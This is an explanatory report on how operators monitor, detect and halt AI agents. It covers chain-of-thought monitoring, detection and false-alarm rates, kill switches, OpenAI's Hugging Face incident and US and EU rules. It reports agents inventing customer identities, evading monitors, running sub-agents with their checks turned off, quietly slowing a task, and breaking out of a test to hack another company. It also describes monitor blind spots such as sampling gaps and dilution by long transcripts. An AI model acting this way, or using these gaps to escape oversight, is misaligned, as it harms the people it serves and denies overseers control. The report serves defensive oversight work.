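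One reason was that the models made up customer and order details. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of its shop runs. In an unguarded run, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted the invented identity and gave the agent access to an account. The benchmark marked the task as a success. The verifier would probably have allowed the search too, because its prompt included an instruction to approve tools that search for a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session.

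The agents were also bad at finding another way after a block, and extra attempts helped little. The verifier allowed three tries per turn, after which the system ran the last proposal anyway. In the 28 runs that reached this limit, the verifier rejected all three proposals for the same reason, and only one run succeeded. In a separate test in the shop, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased the completion rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising it to 80 brought no further gain.

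Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single unreplicated study. The models in that study also performed poorly, completing at most 28.7% of tasks even when runs that broke the rules were counted. The same model proposed and verified each action, so the verifier may have made the same mistakes as the agent.

Systems that steer the agent towards a permitted call have done much better. With Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, Agent-C raised the safe success rate on the airline tasks from 12.0% to 39.3%. The agents tested by He and colleagues, which had a plan to return to after a block, reached 60% to 88% on a later version of the airline test. The studies aren't directly comparable, because each team wrote its own rules and used a different model to play the customer, but they suggest that blocking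 doesn't have to result in a low safe success rate.

### Responses to a blocked call

Suppose the airline's monitor uses live data and blocks the cancellation after the customer has landed. It could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent learns why the call failed and chooses what to do | It may try the same call again or find another forbidden route |
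| Substitute | The monitor hands the customer over to a human instead | Somebody must have chosen a suitable substitute in advance |
| Re-plan | The planner writes a new plan from the current booking | The new plan takes time and needs its own check |
| Ask a person | An employee decides whether to make an exception | The customer waits, and the employee may approve too readily |
| Halt | The run ends | The customer gets no answer, and any unfinished work stays unfinished |

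A refusal works best when it includes what the agent may do instead. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer said he had booked ten hours earlier and wanted a refund. The record showed an older booking, but the agent still planned to issue the refund. The verifier blocked it and returned a message that the ticket didn't qualify, with a suggestion to transfer the customer to a human. The agent told the customer this and, when he insisted, relied on the record and transferred him, which earned full marks on the benchmark.

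A substitute action can itself be dangerous. When another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead, AgentSpec's hand-written collision rule increases the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances. o1's rule for the same purpose made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Agent-C doesn't need a substitute chosen in advance. It has the model propose another call and checks it like the first, though a permitted call may still be useless to the customer.

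The airline could match the response to what went wrong. If the agent has only skipped a check, a refusal with a reason is enough, because the agent can then make the check and continue. A partly flown ticket requires a handover, as the policy already specifies. If a tool has violated its contract, the monitor should halt the run, as Soteria's does. After a halt, the airline still needs someone to finish the customer's case, especially if the agent has cancelled the ticket but not yet paid the refund.

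### Harm from permitted calls

A series of calls can do harm even if each one is permitted. In ProbGuard's household example, the robot may turn on the stove and may fetch a package from the front porch, but it creates a danger if it stays away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that acts only on calls has nothing to block at the ten-minute mark, because staying away isn't a call. ProbGuard can respond because it tracks how long the robot has been away.

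For the airline, the equivalent might be compensation for a delay. A family of three is due $150. The agent pays it, the customer complains again in different words, and the agent pays another $150. Both payments are for the right amount and for a real delay. A rule that allows only one payment per reservation would stop the second:

∀ c, c′ : Compensate. c.rid = c′.rid ⇒ c = c′

This works only within one conversation. If the customer starts a new one, the trace is empty and the rule allows another payment. The monitor therefore has to look up earlier payments in the airline's database, which it can do through Agent-C's queries.

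A limit on each reservation still wouldn't help if the flight-status tool wrongly reported a delay and the agent compensated 200 families once each. The airline could use a shared counter to cap the total that all its agents pay in an hour. The payment system would have to check and update the counter in a single step, or two agents could read the same total just below the cap and both pay.

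## What an operator can see of a running agent

A cap on hourly payments limits the airline's losses but doesn't show which agent is making the payments or why. To find out, someone has to check the records the agents leave. Observability is how much an operator can tell from these records about what an agent is doing and has done.

### Types of record

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a supervisor has approved a refund, and the agent pays it. The model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, may show that the model treated the claim as true. The trace contains the refund call and its amount, and the computer's logs show a connection to the payment company. An identity log, which records the use of credentials, shows which account the agent used. The payment company's records show whether the money moved.

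| Record | What it reveals | What it misses | When it arrives | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | What the agent may intend, and why | Anything the model doesn't write down | Usually before the action | Yes, because the model writes it |
| Tool calls | Each action, its arguments and the reported result | What a program does once the agent has started it | Just before and after each call | Not if the harness stores them out of the agent's reach |
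| Operating-system and network events | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | The purpose, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic | During the action or soon after | Only with enough control of the machine to edit or stop the logging |
| Identity logs | Which account gained access to which system | Who was using the account, if several agents share it | At sign-in or soon after | Rarely, though an agent with someone else's credentials appears under that person's name |
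| State of outside systems | What actually changed | Often, which agent changed it and why | After the effect | It can change the current state, but usually not the other company's history of it |

The trace covers almost everything an agent does if the agent only changes bookings and pays refunds. A coding agent is harder to follow because a single tool call can start a program that does thousands of things. The trace might contain only the command `python3 setup.py`, while the operating system's events show which files the program deleted.

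Those events don't always show that an agent was responsible. In remarks reprinted by Claw Times, Elia Zaitsev of the security company CrowdStrike said that an agent opening a web browser on an employee's computer looks the same as the employee opening it. To tell the two apart, the log has to show which program launched the browser, and most companies' logs can't.

An operator who compares the trace with the payment company's records would notice if a refund tool paid the wrong card but reported success. If the trace shows one refund and the records show two, the tool may have paid twice, or another agent may also have issued a refund.

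Other problems appear only across many calls. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends sending all agents' calls through a gateway and watching for sudden jumps in call volume, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals of permission. The operator also has to keep records long enough to find these patterns. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. The company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

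### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain of thought can reveal a harmful intention before the agent makes any tool call. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its Mythos Preview model, includes results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. A monitor that read only the agents' reasoning flagged 96% of conversations that researchers had selected for stealth, and 97% when they removed direct discussion of the secret goal.

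The monitor did worse on single passages of reasoning that a model wrote while playing a misaligned character, flagging 72% of them. It sometimes missed passages in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, though an operator would probably still want to know about those.

The reasoning may add less than these figures suggest. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the agent's inputs and actions as well as its reasoning, caught 97% of side-task attempts by agents that reasoned at length before acting and 94% by agents that didn't. In this test, the actions alone seem to have revealed nearly as much.

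A chain of thought can also omit important parts of a model's reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons, and cites studies in which models omitted unflattering information. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that a model can't do much step-by-step reasoning about something without writing it down. Mythos Preview does better at programming and mathematics when it can reason in text. It did equally well at mathematics when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't encoding hidden information in the wording.

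This is more reassuring about complicated schemes than about simple errors. An agent can pay a family $300 instead of $150 for a delay without long reasoning, so its chain of thought might contain nothing about the error.

Researchers also disagree about how reliable chain-of-thought monitoring is on complicated tasks. A 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, supports Anthropic's view, while *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring is not guaranteed to work just because a model needs a chain of thought to do the task. The question is difficult partly because a chain of thought can omit some of the model's reasoning and still reveal a harmful plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for separate evidence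 on whether the text reflects the model's reasoning and whether a monitor can use it to detect harmful plans.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. If the program that scores the model's work during training can read that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, regardless of what it then does. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring program in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's August report, gives a rate of 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview, the most exposed of these models, is also among those better at avoiding monitors in tests. But it is more capable than earlier models, so the exposure may not be the reason.

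Developers can try to avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor for risky training environments, which the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training can also make a chain of thought easier to monitor.

The airline may never see the full reasoning. ai.rud.is explains that Anthropic gives customers a summary by default to make it harder for competitors to train models on the reasoning. With Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens much of what the agent writes between tool calls.

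Future models might do much of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed a competitive model of this kind among the developments that could undermine its safety assessment. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September Fortune article about safety experts who worry that the reported architecture of OpenAI's Astra makes models harder to control.

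### Finding the agent behind an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the operator needs to know which agent to stop. Suppose the payment company's records show 200 refunds in an hour, all from an account called `refund-service`. If twelve agents and a nightly script share the account, the operator can't tell which of them issued the refunds. Revoking the account's credentials would interrupt all of them, including those serving customers properly.

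The operator also needs to know what else the agent has access to and whether it has started any sub-agents, which do part of its work and may keep running after it stops. If the agent can change bookings as well as pay refunds, somebody has to check the bookings too. When CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for agents, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part was knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it had done.

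An incident at Anthropic, which ai.rud.is recounts from the August report, shows how sub-agents can go unnoticed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, and staff discovered the sub-agents because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

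A more useful log entry for the airline might look like this:

```
time         14:02:31
agent        refunds-07
started by   triage-02, started by employee 4417
credential   refunds-07-key
call         Refund-Resv("RES123", 150)
```

With this entry, the operator can stop `refunds-07` and then look for anything else that `triage-02` started. An inventory of agents would list the systems each agent can reach and the person responsible for that agent. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends keeping such an inventory and giving each agent's workload a separate identity. Sherlock adds that an agent's identity should be separate from that of the person who launched it.

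Many companies don't work this way. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives figures from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Respondents could report more than one method of identifying agents.

| How the organisation identifies its agents | Share |
|---|---|
| By an application or workload identity | 52% |
| By a shared or generic service account | 43% |
| By a dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
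| By a human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Security Point Break (2026) gives the wording as "cannot very clearly distinguish", so the 68% may include organisations that can usually tell. In the same survey, 79% said agents create new access paths that are hard to monitor.

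Aembit, which sells software for managing this kind of access, published the survey jointly with the Alliance and says it covered more than 200 organisations. Aembit also says a company's system may confirm that an action was authorised without showing whether a person or an agent started it.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a similar problem from a survey of more than 300 security chiefs and executives. Fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta also sells identity software. Both surveys relied on people's accounts of their own organisations. A practical test, such as asking staff to trace a sample of actions to the agents behind them, would provide better evidence.

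### Unmonitored agents and unread records

A company that keeps detailed records may still examine only some of them. Anthropic uses AI monitors to review its own staff's use of agents, but the monitors work after the fact and only sample much of the traffic. One monitor reads all the model's output, including its reasoning, from the most common agent software. Another, which also reads the agent's inputs, samples 25% of the calls that agents in that software use to take actions. For most other traffic that involves tools, it samples 0.2%.

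If a monitor samples each call independently with probability s, the chance that it examines at least one call in a run of n calls is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 25% of calls are sampled, a run of ten calls has a 94% chance of having at least one sampled. If 0.2% are sampled, even a run of 100 calls has only an 18% chance. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

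Monitoring can also stop without anybody noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons risks didn't block anything in conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges took place in that time. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

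*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping the log independent of the blocking and regularly testing the alarm with a case that should trigger it. The airline could attempt a forbidden refund on a dummy booking each morning. If no alarm followed, staff would know the monitor had failed.

In other cases, the evidence exists but nobody reads it. The same blog post describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent grew concerned about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods and just refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores stayed normal, and researchers noticed only after three days, when slow progress led someone to open the notebook.

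Other failures took far longer to discover. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents during the company's evaluations, the earliest of which went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The model being evaluated had recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor looking only for intent to cause harm might have missed this reasoning, because the model believed that nobody would be hurt.

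### Detection rates

When monitors do examine a harmful run, their success depends heavily on the test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, in ten trials of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring for Opus 4.6 caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so it caught an average of between 23% and 47% of the attacks per trial.

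The monitoring appendix of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 doesn't include this test, and its results on other tests are much better. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial runs with subtle attacks, all 37 simple attack runs from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 attack runs from researchers connected with Apollo Research. It also caught all five real runs that staff had altered to include an attack. Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation. The attacks behind the Axios figure were probably harder, but a difference this large means that a detection rate is of little use without a description of the test.

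Two months later, Anthropic published results for the monitor that reads both inputs and outputs. The newer version reasons before giving a verdict, which the earlier one did not do.

| Test | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena side-task attempts, with agent reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Successful side tasks in a private test closer to Anthropic's own work (69 runs) | 70% | 93% |
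| MonitorBench, hard cases (20 runs, three trials each) | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after a long harmless transcript | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with long harmless transcripts before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Outside tester's attack strategies that mostly failed to get past the monitor | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The same tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

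The newer version was much better on the private test but slightly worse on the hard cases. It also flagged over three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of its gains may come from flagging more traffic overall.

The results for long transcripts matter to an operator who checks a run only at the end. Anthropic runs its monitor many times during a run, so Anthropic considers the test with harmless text on both sides less representative of its own use.

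The outside tester came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. The best strategy's result shows that a monitor with high average scores can still fail almost every time against someone who knows its weak points. Anthropic acknowledges that there are also simple ways to turn monitoring off. It thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit them unless its prompt describes them, partly because the model didn't name them when asked to guess the most important weaknesses.

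### False alarms

As with blocks by Claude Code's classifier, most of a monitor's alarms will be false if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor catches half of these, and 0.1% of harmless runs also set it off. A million runs would give these results:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

About 50 of 1,050 alarms are real, or 1 in 21. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

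pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that are harmful, r is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that set it off.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more harmful runs. If the monitor caught every harmful run, 1 alarm in 11 would be real. If it still caught only half but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, 1 in 3 would be real.

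A rate of 1 in 10,000 is plausible for some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses, according to hugobowne's summary of the company's data in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The true rate may be higher because the monitoring may have missed some attempts. The rate per run may also be higher, because a run usually contains many responses.

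Serious incidents are rarer. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. If each incident was one run, the rate is about 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, about 1 in 95 alarms from the same monitor would be real.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose Anthropic's newer monitor flags 1% of a million runs and catches 90% of the 100 harmful ones. That gives 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real, or 1 in 111. Anthropic's second check discards 95% of alarms, which would leave 500. In a small test, it kept four of five harmful transcripts that staff had planted in a day's traffic. At that rate, about 72 of the 500 would be real, or 1 in 7.

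But the second stage can also discard real problems. The first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the second stage didn't pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was because the filter focuses on more dangerous kinds of misbehaviour. An airline would need to set its filter differently, since it wants to catch accidental deletions and mistaken refunds.

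People can then read only a small part of what remains. The Opus 4.6 monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. After filtering, a researcher read AI-written summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April, researchers were reading about 50 a week.

For the airline, the number of alarms matters as much as the share that are real. If its agents handle 10,000 conversations a day, the monitor in the first example would raise about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days. An employee who spent ten minutes on each could check a day's alarms in under two hours. If every alarm stopped the agent automatically, then for each harmful conversation it stopped, the airline would interrupt about 20 harmless ones and miss another harmful one.

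## Deciding when to stop an agent

In the airline example, only 1 in 21 of the monitor's alarms is real, so staff can't treat every alarm as an emergency. But when one is real, the agent may be paying out thousands of dollars a minute while they investigate. The airline therefore has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop and who may order one.

### Triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit. A program counts refunds per hour, money spent or minutes since the task began, and stops the agent when the count reaches a preset number. The program doesn't interpret anything, so it acts at once, and a persuasive message from the agent has no effect. But the limit doesn't adjust to circumstances. Suppose the airline normally pays ten refunds an hour and sets the limit at 50. When a storm grounds 30 flights, the limit stops the agent just as hundreds of customers become entitled to refunds.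 On an ordinary day, a faulty agent could pay 40 wrong refunds an hour without reaching the limit.

A monitor can catch problems that a count misses, such as an agent that pays a normal number of refunds to the wrong people. Most alarms are false, so the airline might let an alarm stop the agent only if a second, unrelated signal also indicates a problem, since few harmless conversations would trigger both. For example, the airline might stop the agent if the monitor flags a conversation and the payment company's records show three refunds on one booking.

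People can also stop an agent for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks and made available to a limited number of staff. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. Limits for these failures would have been hard to set beforehand because nobody had seen them.

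### Authority to stop and restart

The person who first notices a fault often isn't responsible for the agent. At the airline, it might be a call-centre worker who hears from five customers in ten minutes about refunds they never asked for. If only the head of IT can stop the agent, the refunds continue until the worker reaches them. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, so it makes sense to let many people stop an agent and only a few restart it. Emergency stops in factories work similarly.

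The airline has to write these permissions down for each agent before anything goes wrong, including who covers at night and what evidence a restart requires. It should also promise not to punish anyone who stops an agent in good faith. An employee who expects blame will look for more proof first, which adds to the delay.

### The cost of delay

After a fault begins, the number of wrong actions an agent takes is roughly

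actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt) + actions already queued

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue 30 wrong refunds a minute. The monitor takes 4 minutes to raise an alarm, and the stop command takes 2 minutes to take effect. Another 25 refunds are waiting in a queue and will go out anyway. If a manager takes 30 minutes to decide, the number of wrong refunds is

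30 × (4 + 30 + 2) + 25 = 1,105

If the alarm stops the agent automatically, the number is

30 × (4 + 0 + 2) + 25 = 205

The airline could also give staff a few minutes to cancel an automatic stop. The table assumes that each refund is $150.

| How the airline decides | Decision time | Wrong refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stops the agent | None | 205 | $30,750 |
| The alarm stops the agent unless someone objects within 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 355 | $53,250 |
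| A manager investigates first | 30 minutes | 1,105 | $165,750 |

With an automatic stop, 120 of the 205 refunds go out before the alarm, 60 go out while the stop command takes effect, and 25 come from the queue. The airline would then gain most from faster detection. A monitor that raised the alarm after one minute would prevent another 90 wrong refunds.

The formula assumes a constant rate, so its figure is too low for an agent that starts sub-agents and speeds up. It also counts actions rather than damage, and at PocketOS a single request deleted the live database.

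### The cost of a false stop

Stopping a healthy agent also costs money. Customers wait, staff have to take over by hand, and some cases stay half finished. Suppose a false stop costs the airline $2,000. When the fault is real, a 30-minute investigation lets through 900 more refunds than an automatic stop, which cost $135,000. If p is the share of alarms that are real, stopping automatically is cheaper on average when

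p × $135,000 > (1 − p) × $2,000

This holds when p is above about 1.5%, or 1 alarm in 68. Since 1 alarm in 21 is real, the airline should let the alarm stop the agent, even though 20 of every 21 stops will be mistakes.

The answer changes for a slower agent. If a fault produces one wrong refund every five minutes, the agent will issue six during a 30-minute investigation, at a total cost of $900. If a false stop costs $100, stopping the agent automatically is worthwhile only when more than 1 alarm in 10 is real. If 1 alarm in 21 is real, a person should investigate before stopping the agent.

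This comparison favors the person because it assumes that whoever investigates always reaches the right answer. It also leaves out the risk that someone sets off an automatic stop on purpose. A customer who learned which messages trigger the alarm could keep shutting down the airline's refund service.

The airline can reduce the disruption from false stops by withdrawing only the refund tool, so the agent can still answer questions about flights, or by pausing the agent in a state from which staff can resume it. These limited stops are easier to automate, and they prevent further refunds while staff investigate.

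### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

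| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation and find the message channel. On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation isn't required |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that somebody has gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
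| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | The security tool raises another alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and blocks the evaluation from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of research models |
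| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI had a report from its own staff more than six weeks before the break-in and an alert two weeks before it, so detection wasn't the main failure in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

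The May observation seems not to have reached the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July response didn't know about the message channel or understand why it mattered. By then, both the internal team and the June responders had seen the channel.

On 27 June, the responders knew which evaluation had caused the alert, but the on-call staff still advised letting the evaluation run. They may have done so because it was a test of hacking ability, where an alert about suspicious network activity can look like a sign that the test is working. Staff needed to ask whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or OpenAI's own systems.

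Stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the break-in, because agents in later runs carried it out. The restart on 7 July probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Before approving a restart, somebody should have been able to explain what the agents had been doing, including the messages.

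Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. After the alert arrived, OpenAI still had to connect it to the evaluation, so it probably spent some of this time finding out which agents to stop. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

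The last entry in the table shows how hard it can be to confirm that everything has stopped. Six days after staff reported the whole family of models shut down, they found another version that had been getting little use. The airline could make the same mistake if it stopped every refund agent on its list but the list was missing one.

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident differ slightly on the early response. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, says they "should have".

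### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Under a rule in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it would now need evidence that it was safe to continue.

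The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had paged staff at once and they couldn't dismiss it, they would have had to pause the evaluation at about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The benefit is less certain for 27 June, because staff might have dismissed the alert as a false alarm given that hacking was part of the test.

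OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If both steps took their full time, the pause would come an hour after detection. That is quick compared with a break-in that developed over several days, but an agent issuing 30 wrong refunds a minute would issue 1,800 in that hour, plus any before detection or while the pause took effect.

In August 2026, OpenAI was still building a way to stop evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond within a short time. It was also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or test. In addition, it was working on clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its end goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

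The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, having improved the monitor during its investigation specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how early the monitor would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. Paging the security team also doesn't in itself stop an agent, as the June alert showed.

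OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

In a much broader stop, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems. Forlini describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Some larger runs stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. The company says the security work brought great cost and delay, which suggests why staff might hesitate to stop a run on weak evidence.

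### Halting one agent and shutting down a model

OpenAI developed the models in this incident and also ran the agents, so it could stop both. The airline runs its agent on another company's model. It can halt the agent by stopping the harness or removing the agent's access to the refund tool, while other businesses' agents continue to run on the same model.

If the developer shuts down the model instead, the airline's agent can't choose any more actions, but neither can any other customer's agent. Refunds that the airline's software has already sent will still go through. Unlike the airline, the developer can't normally tell whether a particular refund breaks the airline's policy. It could suspend just the airline's account, which would spare other customers but might stop all the airline's agents.

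A developer can't reach every copy of a model once it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point similarly points out that somebody would have to find all the AI on phones, laptops and company networks before shutting it down.

A sudden shutdown can also harm businesses whose agents were working properly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in the same article that it could disrupt their work overnight, and advises them to have alternative models ready. The advice is sensible, but an automatic switch to another model could undo a safety stop. If a false instruction in the airline's records caused the wrong refunds, the replacement model might read the same instruction and keep paying them. If the shutdown was for safety, a person should approve the switch.

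Many companies may not be ready to halt even their own agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Some of these organisations may have an untested kill switch, but they can't know how long it takes to work, so they have no reliable halting time for the delay formula.

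### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a time limit for stopping a system.

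High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control, so the airline's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Bills in the US Congress

Most of the American proposals concern developers shutting down models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and ITPro describe several bills, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

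| Bill | Who could order or trigger a stop | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Frontier Act | The Secretary of Commerce, if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer, under the Senate bill | Blocked from fast-track passage in the Senate on 16 September. A House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
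| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody. A federal standards institute would write guidelines on tracking and controlling agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September |

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant to a business like the airline, because its guidelines would cover how organisations keep track of agents and monitor their actions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and a company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account and shut the model down completely. The bill would also require the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities.

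The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had done so. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

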